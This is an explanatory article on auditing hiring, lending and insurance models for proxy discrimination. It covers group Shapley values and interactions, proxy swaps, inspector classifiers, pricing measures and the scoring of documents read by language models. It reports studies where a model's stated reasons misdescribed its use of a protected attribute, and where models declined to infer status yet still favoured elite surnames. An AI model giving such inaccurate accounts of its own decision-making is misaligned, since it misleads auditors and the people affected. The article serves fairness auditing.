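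Marginal filling increases the computation needed for each value. An auditor who sampled 10,000 sets and averaged each over 10,000 background records would need at least 100 million model outputs. In *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) draw a set and a background record together each time, which reduces the work to about 10,000 draws. They extend this method from ordinary Shapley values to group scores and Owen values, and prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. A group interaction needs four model outputs per draw instead of two because it compares four sets.

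With conditional filling, grouping reduces the number of distributions the auditor must estimate but does not make each estimate more accurate. For variance-based scores, Ruess proposes fitting the model once as a sum of polynomials. The auditor can then calculate the effects of different sets from the same coefficients, as long as the model and population stay the same.

### Stability after retraining

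A group score can stay the same when retraining shifts a model from one proxy to another. For example, the earlier models 12·q·p1 and 12·q·p2 both have a group interaction of 12 under baseline filling for an applicant whose features all equal 1. Miroshnikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with the models (1 + α)·x1 + (1 − α)·x2 + x3, where x1 and x2 are almost equal. Any α between 0 and 1 gives almost the same outputs on real data. Under marginal filling, moving from α = 0 to α = 1 doubles x1's score and reduces x2's score to zero, but their combined score hardly changes.

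Their general result is that models with similar outputs for real people always have similar scores under conditional filling. Under marginal filling, the models' single-feature scores can differ greatly, but their group scores are similar if the groups are independent of one another. The scores of individual features within a group are not guaranteed to be similar. For example, when the model switches from p1 to p2, the Owen values change from 6 and 0 to 0 and 6, while their total stays at 6.

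Independence between groups is hard to meet in a discrimination audit, because qualifications are often unevenly distributed between the protected group and other applicants. In an extreme case, half of the applicants are qualified, and they are exactly the members of the protected group. The models 12·q and 12·q·a then give every real applicant the same output. Marginal filling gives a group interaction of 0 for the first and 6 for the second, even if the auditor has included every proxy for membership in the feature group. Conditional filling gives −6 for both, which is stable but measures only the overlap between qualification and membership. To find out which model the employer uses, the auditor would have to submit invented applicants who are qualified but not members, or members but not qualified.

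## How can an auditor check a group score by other means?

A group score can mislead an auditor if she left a proxy out of the group or if opposite effects cancelled in the average. Recalculating the score would not reveal either problem, but she can change the proxies and see whether the decision changes, test whether Shapley values differ between groups of people, compare the model's outputs with outputs that avoid inferring race, or search inside the model.

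### Changing all the proxies at once

The most direct check is to submit each applicant twice, first with their own details and then with the same qualifications but every proxy set to a reference person's value. In the model that multiplies q by the average of twelve proxies, this lowers the score of a qualified applicant whose proxies all equal 1 from 12 points to 0. Changing only one proxy would lower it by 1 point. Under the two-of-three rule, changing one proxy doesn't affect that applicant's score, but changing all three lowers it by 12 points.

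With baseline filling, this change in output is what the group adds after all the other features. The auditor can check an interaction by repeating the swap with q set to 0. If q is the only feature outside the group, the group interaction equals the original change minus the new one, which is 12 − 0 = 12 in the averaging model.

Swapping the proxies for only one applicant can still miss an effect. In the earlier model, which gives 12 points for any two of a qualification, a referral and inferred membership, an applicant with all three loses nothing when the proxies change, but an applicant with only the qualification and inferred membership loses all 12 points. The auditor therefore has to run the test on many applicants.

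Barach (2026) built an audit tool that uses such swaps in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. The tool separates the qualifications an employer may use from protected attributes and their close proxies. It sets the protected inputs to the advantaged group's values and flags the decision if the new score falls on the other side of the cut-off.

Barach tested the tool on two models trained for the study. The first used the Adult census data and treated an income above $50,000 as selection by an employer. Education, weekly hours and type of employment were treated as qualifications, and sex, race and being 40 or older were the protected attributes. The second used the COMPAS records, with race as the protected attribute. Both models received the protected attributes as inputs, so the experiments show that swaps detect direct use of these attributes, but not how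 well they detect hidden proxies.

On the Adult data, the swap changed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. Barach used AUC to compare scores for identifying these decisions. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen changed decision above a randomly chosen unchanged one, and guessing gives 0.5. The size of the change in output had an AUC of 0.963, while the protected features' share of all attributed credit had an AUC of 0.265, worse than guessing.

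The proxies' share of an applicant's score doesn't show whether they changed the decision, because it doesn't account for how close the applicant is to the cut-off. Suppose an employer accepts applicants with at least 10 points. One applicant gets 1 point from qualifications and 3 from proxies. The proxies supply 75% of the score, but the employer rejects this applicant with or without them. Another applicant gets 9 points from qualifications and 2 from proxies. The proxies supply only 18% of this score, but the employer would reject the applicant without them.

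These results don't count against group scores in general. The 0.963 is partly built in, because the measure uses the same swap that defines which decisions changed. Barach also warns against using the size of attributions, but the score that failed was a share. In a linear model, the change in output equals the sum of the protected features' Shapley values when the advantaged group is the reference, so the measure that succeeded is closely related to a group score. An auditor should report the group score in points and compare it with each applicant's distance from the cut-off.

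The auditor should also run the swap through the model itself and measure the change in score. In one of Barach's cases, an applicant scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 after the swap. The tool's explanation, which comes from a linear approximation, attributes about 10 points of this 38-point difference to sex, 7 to age and 5 to race, or little more than half in total.

The paper does not explain why the swap changed more decisions from selected to rejected than the reverse. It would have rejected 7.1% of applicants who had been selected, as a share of all applicants, and selected only 0.90% who had been rejected. Giving people the advantaged group's values should rarely lower their scores, so either one of the attributes favoured the group that Barach labelled disadvantaged, or the reference values differed from the paper's description. Publishing the exact reference values and swapping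 sex, race and age separately would help to settle this. Separate swaps also reveal opposite effects that cancel in a joint swap.

Reversing every flagged decision raised women's selection rate as a share of men's from 7.8% to 44.9%, still well below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which are correlated with sex. A swap changes only the inputs the auditor lists, so a gap that remains may come from proxies she missed or from real differences in qualifications.

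### Swaps that create impossible applicants

Leaving a proxy off the list can also cause a false alarm. Suppose p1 and p2 always agree among real applicants and the model is 12·q + 10·p1 − 10·p2. Changing both proxies together leaves every score the same. If the auditor changes only p1 from 1 to 0, the score falls by 10 points, but no real applicant has p1 = 0 and p2 = 1.

Changing the values of even a complete group can make them conflict with features outside it. Almost everyone listed as a husband in the Adult data is a man, so changing sex but not relationship creates records of female husbands. A model trained on these data has almost no examples of such records, so its output for them could be arbitrary.

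The auditor can reduce this problem by copying all the proxies together from a real person in the other group who has similar qualifications. She should repeat the swap with several such people, because any one of them may be unusual, and report the range of results. If nobody suitable exists, she has to invent an applicant, and the result only shows how the model would treat such a person if one applied. This can still be useful, as in the earlier case where she could distinguish 12·q from 12·q·a only by using invented applicants.

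### Predicting race from the Shapley values

The equal-treatment test by Mougan and colleagues works without a list of proxies. The auditor calculates every feature's Shapley value for each person, then trains a second classifier, called an inspector, to predict the protected attribute from all these values together. If the inspector predicts better than chance for people it was not trained on, the features contribute differently to the two groups' outputs.

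This test can detect credit that is spread over many features. Suppose a model computes 12 times the average of the eleven weak proxies from the earlier example, each of which matches group membership for 70% of applicants. With baseline filling, each positive proxy has a Shapley value of 1.09 points, below a reporting threshold of 2. An inspector that used one proxy's values would have an AUC of 0.70, while one that used all eleven would have an AUC of 0.97. The inspector learns which scores to combine, so the auditor does not have to choose a group of features.

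The test on Shapley values can also detect effects that cancel in the output. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group through one feature and disadvantages it through another, so that the two groups' outputs have the same distribution. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares the test on Shapley values with the same test on inputs and on outputs, using artificial and census data, to see where such differences appear.

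The table shows this comparison for four simple models. In all of them, p1 and p2 each match membership for 90% of applicants, with independent errors, and experience (e) is unrelated to membership or the proxies. The figures are the AUCs an ideal inspector would reach with baseline filling.

| Model | From the inputs | From the Shapley values | From the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10·e | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
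| 10·p1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5·p1 + 5·p2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10·p1 − 10·p2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

An auditor can predict group membership from the inputs equally well in every row, even when the model ignores both proxies. Shapley values reflect only the inputs the model uses, so the inspector does not flag 10·e. In the last row, the output contains no information about membership, but the Shapley values show that the model uses two strong proxies.

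A high AUC doesn't prove that the model uses proxies improperly. For the ten past applicants and the model 12·q, the inspector reaches 0.80 because more of the group members are qualified. The AUC also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a model computes 12·q + 0.01·a, an inspector could identify every group member from a 0.01-point bonus that would hardly ever change a decision.

The result also depends on the type of inspector. In the earlier example where X1 is −2, −1, 1 or 2 and the protected attribute is its square, the Shapley value of X1 under marginal filling is X1 itself. A decision tree can use this value to predict the attribute perfectly, while a linear inspector does no better than guessing. The auditor should therefore try a flexible inspector before she accepts an AUC of 0.5.

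Small samples make the result uncertain. Even if the groups do not differ, the AUC varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 when the auditor tests 50 people from each group and about 0.01 with 1,000 from each. An AUC of 0.58 would be weak evidence of a difference in the smaller sample but strong evidence in the larger one. Ferrara describes how to calculate the smallest disparity that a fairness audit can detect in a group of a given size. If the auditor reports a similar figure for the inspector, readers are less likely to take a finding of no difference in a small sample as proof of equal treatment.

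Single-feature Shapley values don't show whether proxies interact with a qualification q in a model. To test this, the auditor can train the inspector on the interaction scores between q and each other feature. If the model adds 6·q to 6 times the average of the eleven proxies, these scores are all zero and the inspector's AUC is 0.5. If the model multiplies q by 12 times that average, the inspector's AUC among qualified applicants is 0.97.

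### Measuring distance from prices that avoid inference

Insurers may charge more for higher risks, but the law often forbids them from using certain characteristics directly. In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) measure how much a set of prices depends on guessing such a characteristic from permitted information.

Let μ(x,d) be the expected claims cost of a customer with permitted characteristics x who belongs to group d. An insurer that leaves out d and predicts costs as accurately as possible from x alone charges

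μ(x) = Σ μ(x,d) · P(d | x)

where the sum runs over the groups. P(d | x) is the probability that someone with those characteristics belongs to group d, so the price includes a guess about group membership. To avoid the guess, the insurer can give each group's cost the same weight for every customer:

π*(x) = c + Σ v(d) · μ(x,d)

Here c is a constant, and the weights v(d) are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. The measure of proxy discrimination is the smallest average squared distance between the actual prices and any prices of this form, divided by the variance of the actual prices. It is 0 if the actual prices have the permitted form, and it cannot exceed 1.

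In the paper's main example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of belonging to group 1 is x, and the expected cost is ½ + x + d. An insurer that ignores d charges ½ + 2x. Half of the increase with x comes from the cost of x itself, and the other half from the rising probability of group 1. The closest permitted price is 1 + x, which gives a measure of ¼. A price of 3x has the same average as the insurer's price but charges more at high values of x, which raises the measure to 4/9.

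Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to a motor insurance portfolio with 41,608 claims and five ethnic groups. The insurer recorded ethnicity but did not use it to set prices. Group 1 had 36 claims per 100 policy years, compared with 23 to 26 for the others. Prices fitted without ethnicity scored 0.00277 on the measure, so their typical distance from the closest permitted prices was about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. The effect was largest for young drivers in group 1. The researchers judged the overall figure substantial after comparing it with deliberately distorted prices.

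Differences between ethnic groups' average prices accounted for 6.4% of the variance in prices fitted without ethnicity, and 5.3% in a version designed to avoid inferring ethnicity. The remaining differences come from permitted characteristics that are unevenly distributed between the groups.

Lindholm and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the distance among the inputs and find which are responsible. They define the value of a set of inputs as how much of the variance in the gap between actual and permitted prices the set can explain. The scores add up to the distance, so the auditor knows the total before she sees how it is divided. The largest share went to an input whose name the researchers withheld for commercial reasons. One of its categories contained 17% of group 1 but less than 2% of every other group.

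Under the definition that Lindholm and colleagues use, exact Shapley values cannot be negative, because learning another input can never reduce the variance that a set of inputs explains. They report negative scores for some inputs and interpret them as a sign that these inputs reduce proxy discrimination. These negative scores must instead come from the neural network and sampling method they used to approximate the scores.

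An auditor could use the measure for hiring if she replaced claims costs with job performance, but the permitted scores would depend on how the employer had rated its staff. If managers underrated people from certain schools, that bias would become part of expected performance, and the measure could be 0 for a model that reproduced it.

### Separating direct effects from inference

The distance can also be 0 when a price does depend on inference. If the probability of group 1 in the example were 0.75 − 0.5x, the insurer that ignores d would charge 1.25 + 0.5x. Group 1 becomes less likely as x rises, which offsets half of the direct cost of x. The distance is still 0 because the weights may sum to less than 1, so this price has a permitted form.

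A later measure detects this. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, use the characteristics x twice in the price formula:

ν(x,x′) = Σ μ(x,d) · P(d | x′)

The direct effect is the slope with respect to x, which affects expected costs. The proxy effect is the slope with respect to x′, which affects only the guess about the group. In the changed example, the direct effect is +1 and the proxy effect is −0.5, which add up to the price's slope of 0.5. With two groups, the proxy effect equals the change in the probability of group 1 multiplied by the difference between the groups' expected costs. It is therefore zero if the input does not help predict the group or if the groups have the same expected costs.

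Abootalebi and colleagues studied gender in two insurance datasets. In the first, with 100,000 motor policies, women's expected claims were about 33% lower than those of otherwise similar men, and the proportion of women fell slightly with age. The proxy effect of age was much smaller than its direct effect. When the researchers made the relationship between age and gender ten times steeper in simulated data, the proxy effect grew about tenfold but remained smaller than the direct effect.

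The second dataset had about 172,600 records and eleven categorical inputs, for which slopes have no meaning. Abootalebi and colleagues converted the categories to numerical coordinates and changed one input at a time for 1,000 customers. For each change, they added up the direct and proxy effects along a straight line between the old and new coordinates. The typical direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the typical proxy effect was 0.24%. An auditor who measured only the total effect would have missed a conflict in one influential category. The category directly lowered the predicted number of claims, but customers in it were more likely to be women, which slightly raised the prediction.

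Changing one input at a time could underestimate the effect of proxies that share information. If surname, postcode and school all suggest the same group, changing only the surname may barely affect the guess. An auditor should therefore also change all the suspected proxies together. The measure describes prices calculated from estimated group costs and probabilities, so the auditor would have to estimate both to use it. The results would apply to an employer's model only if that model behaved similarly.

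### Searching inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's code can search directly for hidden use of race. This approach goes back to *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, and Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson developed it further for linear regression. The auditor breaks the model into intermediate calculations and tests each one. A calculation counts as proxy use only if its result is associated with the protected attribute and changing that result affects the output.

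In the two-school example, the model 12·q·(p1 XOR p2) computes p1 XOR p2, which equals 1 exactly when the applicant is a woman. To measure the influence of this calculation, the auditor can replace its result with that of a randomly chosen applicant. The new result differs half of the time and affects the output only for the half of applicants who are qualified, so the replacement changes 25% of the outputs. The search finds this combination of inputs even though neither school input alone reveals sex.

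The result can depend on how the developer wrote the model. Code that adds q·p1, q·p2 and so on one at a time gives the same output as code that first averages the proxies, but it never calculates the average separately. For code like this, the search has to include combinations of terms, as Yeom and colleagues' search does for linear models.

An auditor without internal access can use CONDOR, a related test from Ferrara's thesis. It removes the parts of a ranking and of the protected attribute that observed features can explain, then tests whether the remainders are still associated. She should use only legitimate qualifications as those features. If she included every input the model uses, they would explain the whole ranking, and the test could not find any proxy among them.

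### Choosing a test and interpreting disagreement

The tests need different data and address different meanings of "depends on race". None of them alone shows that race causes a difference in the world.

| Test | Data on the protected attribute | Access to the model | Meaning addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing all proxies | Needed only to choose reference values | Queries | Output changes when inputs change |
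| Inspector trained on Shapley values | Yes | Queries | Association between race and feature contributions |
| Distance from permitted prices | Yes, with recorded outcomes | Prices only | Association through inference, given expected costs |
| Direct and proxy effects | Yes, with recorded outcomes | Estimated costs and group probabilities | Association through inference, separate from direct effects |
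| Search inside the model | Yes | Code or parameters | Association with race and influence on the output |

If a group interaction is zero but changing the proxies alters many decisions, the auditor can often find out why. She can check whether effects cancel across the features outside the group. The proxies may also affect the output without interacting with anything, in which case the group's own Shapley value should show that effect.

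If changing the proxies has no effect but the inspector still predicts race, the auditor may have missed a proxy, or qualifications may differ between the groups. She can retrain the inspector without the Shapley values of the qualifications and the listed proxies. If it still predicts race better than guessing, that would not prove she missed a proxy, because each remaining Shapley value includes a share of any interaction with the removed features. For example, with the model 12·q·e and baseline filling, the Shapley value of experience is 6·q·e. This value predicts race if qualifications differ between the groups, even if experience is unrelated to race. She should therefore check whether the inputs whose Shapley values the inspector relies on predict race themselves, individually or together. If they do, she can add them to an exploratory group and repeat the swap on untested applicants.

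## How does this work when a language model reads text?

A CV or loan file is not already divided into features the way a table is. Before computing interaction scores for a language model, an auditor has to decide which parts of the document count as players, what replaces a missing part, and how to turn the model's answer into a number.

### Turning a document into a game

The smallest players she could choose are tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. Standard software scores tokens automatically, but one fact may span several of them. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that SHAP, a common program for computing Shapley values, sometimes scored fragments instead of whole words. Using whole words avoids that problem, but a 600-word CV has 179,700 pairs of words to score.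 There are fewer passages, but one sentence can both state a qualification and reveal gender, as in "captain of the women's hockey team", so deleting it removes both.

Stated facts are usually the most useful players. The auditor could treat the captaincy as one player and the word "women's" as another, then write four versions of the sentence so that each fact can appear without the other. The version with neither would say "member of the hockey team". *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) used similarly large units, the five components of an agent's instructions, and could therefore score all 32 sets exactly. Interference between the components reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, so scores from one model may not apply to another.

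Neutral wording serves the same purpose as the reference value in baseline filling. When the model gives ratings on a short scale, rounding can also create an interaction. Suppose two cues each raise a model's underlying rating by 0.3 from a starting point of 3. The model outputs 3 with neither cue or only one, and 4 with both, because 3.6 rounds up. The interaction is 4 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 1, although the underlying effects are additive.

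If the auditor can see the probability p that the model gives to a fixed answer such as "invite", she can avoid rounding by scoring the answer's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose two facts each add 2 to log-odds that start at 0. Their interaction is 0 on the log-odds scale. The probability is 0.50 with neither fact, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.98 with both, so the interaction on the probability scale is −0.28. She therefore has to report the scale as well as the filling method.

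### How text repeats protected information

A first name, the pronouns in a reference and the name of a women's college can each reveal an applicant's gender, so deleting one leaves the others. Even without any obvious cues, the choice of words may hint at gender.

Alexander and colleagues measured this in 8,992 letters recommending applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency. They replaced the applicants' names with placeholders and trained models to predict gender from the remaining text. DistilBERT, a small language model, was almost always right when pronouns and titles were left in. They then changed every explicitly male word to its female counterpart and retrained the model. Its macro F1 score, which gives women and men equal weight, fell from 0.999 to 0.577. Masking the nouns, verbs and adjectives with the highest SHAP scores lowered it only to 0.55. Guessing in proportion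 to each gender's share of the letters would score about 0.5.

The remaining information is weak. The paper's headline accuracy of up to 68% overstates it, because men were the subject of 69% of the letters and always answering "male" would do as well. A larger model, Llama 2, appears to have done this after the masking, so its large fall in F1 does not show that the masking removed gender cues. Words such as "delightful" (more common for women) and "combat" (more common for men) are minor proxies compared with a name or a pronoun, so an auditor with limited time should deal with those stronger cues first.

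### Three cues, any one of which is enough

Suppose a hiring model adds 12 points if a file contains at least one of three gender cues: a woman's first name, the pronoun "she" in a reference, or a women's college. The applicant's file contains all three. If neutral wording replaces every cue outside S, v(S) is 0 when S contains no cue and 12 when it contains at least one.

Any one of the three cues is enough to add the full 12 points, so the score does not change if the auditor removes one or two of them. Removing all three lowers the score by 12.

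In a random order, the first cue to appear receives all 12 points. Each cue comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 4. The joint effect of two cues is 12 − 12 − 12 + 0 = −12 when the third is absent and 12 − 12 − 12 + 12 = 0 when it is present. The SII for every pair is the average of these two values, −6.

| Cues in the file | Fall in score when one is removed | Shapley value of each cue | SII of each pair | Fall in score when all are removed |
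|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | none | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | −6 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.4 | −3 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.33 | 12 |

With three cues, the negative interactions are larger in magnitude than the Shapley values, so the auditor should notice the redundancy. With ten, both would fall below a reporting threshold of 2 points. Adding one cue to a file that has none raises the score by 12 points, however many cues the original file contained, so she should test adding cues to a neutral file as well as deleting them from a full one.

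If the 12 points also require a qualification, the cues split the 12-point interaction with that qualification equally, as the exact copies of group membership did earlier.

### Collecting the cues from a whole document

The members of a text group can be pages apart. A first name may appear in the heading, an email address, the file name and every reference letter, and the auditor has to change every instance together. She should also keep any qualifications attached to the cues she edits. For example, "President of the Society of Women Engineers" can become "president of an engineering society", which keeps the evidence of leadership.

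To measure how the group of cues interacts with a qualification, she needs four versions of the CV. The rest of the CV stays the same in all four, so the group of cues and the qualification are the only players. Suppose the model gives the original 72 points, the version with neutral cues 60, the version without the qualification 50, and the version with both changes 50. The interaction is 72 − 60 − 50 + 50 = 12.

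She can check whether she found all the cues by asking the model to identify the applicant's gender from the neutral version. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) used this kind of question to confirm that edits to teaching applications had changed the race and gender the model reported. If the model's answers across many neutral files are correct more often than chance, some cues remain. As a second check, she can train a classifier like the one for the recommendation letters on the neutral files, which works even if the model doesn't answer the question.

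### Audits that change only the name

Auditors often test hiring models by changing the applicant's name and keeping everything else the same. This test would find no effect in the three-cue example, because the pronoun and the college would remain. It works better on short artificial profiles without other cues, but the auditor then has to work out what the name signals. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) explains that a name can combine ancestry or class with wider cultural and institutional associations. If a model scores Emily above Lakisha, the difference could reflect race, class or both. Using several names for each combination of attributes helps to separate them.

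The study tested eight models with Chilean surnames: ten associated with the elite, ten common and ten rare. The rare surnames helped separate the effect of a name's status from the effect of its rarity. Each model answered 1,032 prompts. Some asked it to divide 100 probability points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Others asked it to score applicants who differed only in name for university places, jobs, fellowships or legal aid.

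Gemini 3.6 Flash scored elite surnames 62 points higher than common ones for high status, but its decisions differed by only 0.01 points. In five of the eight models, the difference in decisions was within the limit set in advance for a negligible difference, 0.1 standard deviations. The estimates for the other three were imprecise or close to the limit. Across models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, but eight models are too few to estimate it well.

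An auditor therefore cannot infer that a name affects a model's decisions just because the model encodes information about the name. The experiment does not rule out name effects in general, since it concerned class rather than race or gender, and Abdullah X cancelled the planned robustness tests when costs exceeded a preset budget. The artificial profiles also gave clear evidence on every criterion, which may have reduced any effect of the names.

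In the same data, the measured effect of a name depends heavily on the reference. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants with elite surnames 2.74 points below the same applicants with no name, but 0.54 points above those with common surnames. The first comparison mostly measures the effect of having any name. An auditor interested in status, race or gender should replace the name with a comparable one as well as removing it.

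When the prompt allowed it, four of the models always declined to infer status. One of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, still gave elite surnames 41 more points than common ones when it had to choose. So if a model refuses to guess the applicant's gender from the auditor's neutral files, that does not prove she has removed every cue, and she should ask the model for a probability instead.

### Removing one item from a full prompt

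The masking in the three-cue example also occurs in real models. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, language models that choose actions such as sending an email or booking a flight. Each of the 450 tasks contained eight removable items. Some, such as the user's current request, were allowed to determine the action, while others, such as an outdated record or an untrusted note, were not. The main models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each task, the researchers scored all 256 subsets of the items by the log-odds of the correct answer and computed exact Harsanyi dividends and Shapley interactions.

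In one task, the user asked for two bags on a flight, but an old preference mentioned four. Qwen3-4B chose two with the full prompt. It chose four after the researchers removed the current request, and two again after they also removed the old preference. A test that removed only the old preference from the full prompt could therefore have made that preference look irrelevant.

This exact pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% across the models. More broadly, once a valid item was missing, removing the unauthorised items changed the action in 24.6% of comparisons. The researchers built the tasks to contain conflicting evidence, so these rates do not estimate how often such errors occur in practice.

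The interaction scores in this study had limits. Unauthorised items' share of the interactions was 2.7 percentage points larger than expected by chance when the scores averaged over incomplete prompts, but not when Liao and colleagues looked only at deletions near the full prompt. A simpler measure of how much the score changed also predicted changed actions slightly better than the Shapley measure (an AUC of 0.849 against 0.813), although combining the two raised the AUC to 0.868. The unauthorised items no longer had the larger share when they were compared with authorised items that also competed with the correct answer.

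None of the items was a protected attribute, but a gender cue could behave like the old preference. It might have no effect in a CV with detailed test results but change the decision when those results are missing. An auditor should test both sparse and complete files and report the results separately, because most applicants may submit complete files.

### Token scores and stated reasons

Token scores alone can draw attention to the wrong input. In *Accept or Deny?* (2025), Azime, Kanubala and colleagues gave language models loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and replaced entries with values from other applications to see which entries mattered. In the American data, the loan's identification number influenced most decisions. In the Ghanaian data, the models did not consistently rely on any one feature. Azime and colleagues call the results inconclusive, and their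 discussion does not quantify the influence of gender.

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes a similar earlier finding, which its discoverer called "token noise", that seemingly uninformative parts of a prompt can have a disproportionate influence. An auditor who finds an identification number at the top of her ranking should change the number in many files and see whether the decisions change. She should also repeat the audit in the format the lender uses. The study tested six formats, from lists of entries to sentences such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan", and the choice of format affected both accuracy and gender gaps.

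Outcome gaps can be unreliable in small samples too. In the American data, one model's approval rates for men and women who deserved a loan differed by 17 percentage points, but random guesses produced a gap of 35 points on the same test.

A model's own account of its reasons cannot replace these measurements. Weller and Barkett (*Whose Alignment?*, 2026) compared stated and measured use of protected attributes in the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 historical lending decisions. They fitted a linear model to each language model's decisions and calculated each attribute's relative weight. Foreign-worker status had an average weight of 0.11 across five language models, close to its 0.13 in the bank's historical decisions. Personal status and sex, a single attribute in the data, had a weight of 0.08, half the bank's 0.16.

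The researchers then described the bank's past policy to the models. The average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, but the weight on sex and personal status stayed almost the same. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the weight on foreign-worker status fell from 0.15 to 0.03, yet Claude labelled that status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. Claude's stated reasons exaggerated its use of a protected attribute here, but another model's might not err in the same direction.

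The measured weights miss interactions because they come from a linear model. A linear model fitted to the earlier model 12·a·q − 6·a, with half of each group qualified, would give membership a weight of zero. The language models were also poor at the task, with accuracy of 44% to 54% on a sample where guessing would achieve 50%, so their weights may differ from those of a system that a bank would use.

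### Tests of interactions between identities

Nobody seems to have published a test of Shapley interactions among cues for a protected attribute in text that a language model reads. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found none. The redundancy in the three-cue example is therefore a plausible mechanism. Separate evidence on gender cues and on agents supports it, but nobody appears to have measured how often it hides discrimination in hiring or lending.

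The nearest study measures interactions between identities that a prompt states openly. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, created 10,000 fictional Indians with varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion, and had 13 open models answer questionnaire items about them. In its simplest form, their measure of the interaction between identities a and b is

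Δ(a,b) = average for a and b together − average for a − average for b + overall average

This is the pair's dividend under conditional filling, where the value function is the average output for people who have the known attributes. The researchers fitted an additive model to remove the effects of the other four attributes, then measured the size of the remaining difference across all answers.

They criticise audits that report an interaction whenever a combination of identities differs more from the average person than either identity does alone. Suppose being a woman raises a model's anxiety rating by 3 points and being Muslim raises its depression rating by 4. A Muslim woman is then 5 points from the average person, further than either identity alone would put her, even though the two effects only add. On artificial data without interactions, the usual rule flagged an average of 66 of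 738 combinations, while the new method flagged an average of 0.09. Rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale increased the errors, and the new method then wrongly flagged at least one combination in 20% of datasets.

In the real models, Rahul and colleagues found interactions in 3.0% of combinations on average. Gender identity and sexual orientation formed the largest pairing in every model. In a second experiment, they varied the identities of a single fictional person and also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The direction of the effects depended on the prompt's wording.

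Studies closer to hiring have mixed results on whether gender and race interact. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that the effect of gender on CV ratings varied by race in several models, in tests it describes as exploratory. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found no evidence of such an interaction when it simulated job-seekers with six models, but it pooled the models, so opposite interactions could have offset one another. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) applied SHAP to identity attributes in prompts about students and reports that testing one attribute at a time substantially underestimates disparities. All three studies vary whole identities, so they cannot show how credit divides among several cues for the same identity.

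### Estimating interactions in long documents

Recent estimators can practically score many more players than exact calculation can. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes one called ProxySHAP. Here "proxy" means a substitute model, not an input that reveals a protected attribute. ProxySHAP samples sets of players, queries the original model for each, and trains decision trees to predict v(S) from which players are present. It then calculates the trees' interactions exactly. An optional correction uses the trees' errors on the sampled sets to estimate what they missed.

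On 54 datasets, including text, images and tables, ProxySHAP was more accurate than earlier estimators, and it ran on problems with more than 1,000 features. Its accuracy for a long CV is harder to establish because the researchers could compare estimates with exact scores only for games of up to 25 players or for special types of model, such as decision trees.

The correction can also make the estimates less accurate, because its random error grows with the number of players and the size of the sets. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players. Without the correction, two cues that never appear on the same path through a tree have an interaction of exactly zero, so that zero is not evidence that the original model treats the cues separately.

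The effect of redundant cues is difficult to detect by sampling. If a file has ten cues and any one of them is enough, the output changes only when all ten are absent. If each player is present in half of the sampled sets, this happens once in 1,024 sets, or about twice in a sample of 2,048. ProxySHAP samples small, medium and large sets equally often, so all ten cues are absent once in 11 sets, or about 186 times in the same sample.

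Screening can reduce the number of players before the full analysis. Liao and colleagues added irrelevant items to their prompts, then selected eight items to analyse in full. Screening items in pairs kept 92% of the unauthorised items when there were 12 items in total and 88% when there were 16. Screening them individually kept 82% and 79%. One would expect this difference if some items matter only in combination.

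If the auditor already knows which cues belong together, she can skip these estimators and use the four versions of the file described above. She still has to repeat each query, because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. If ratings vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, running each version 16 times (64 queries in total) gives the group interaction a standard error of 0.5 points.
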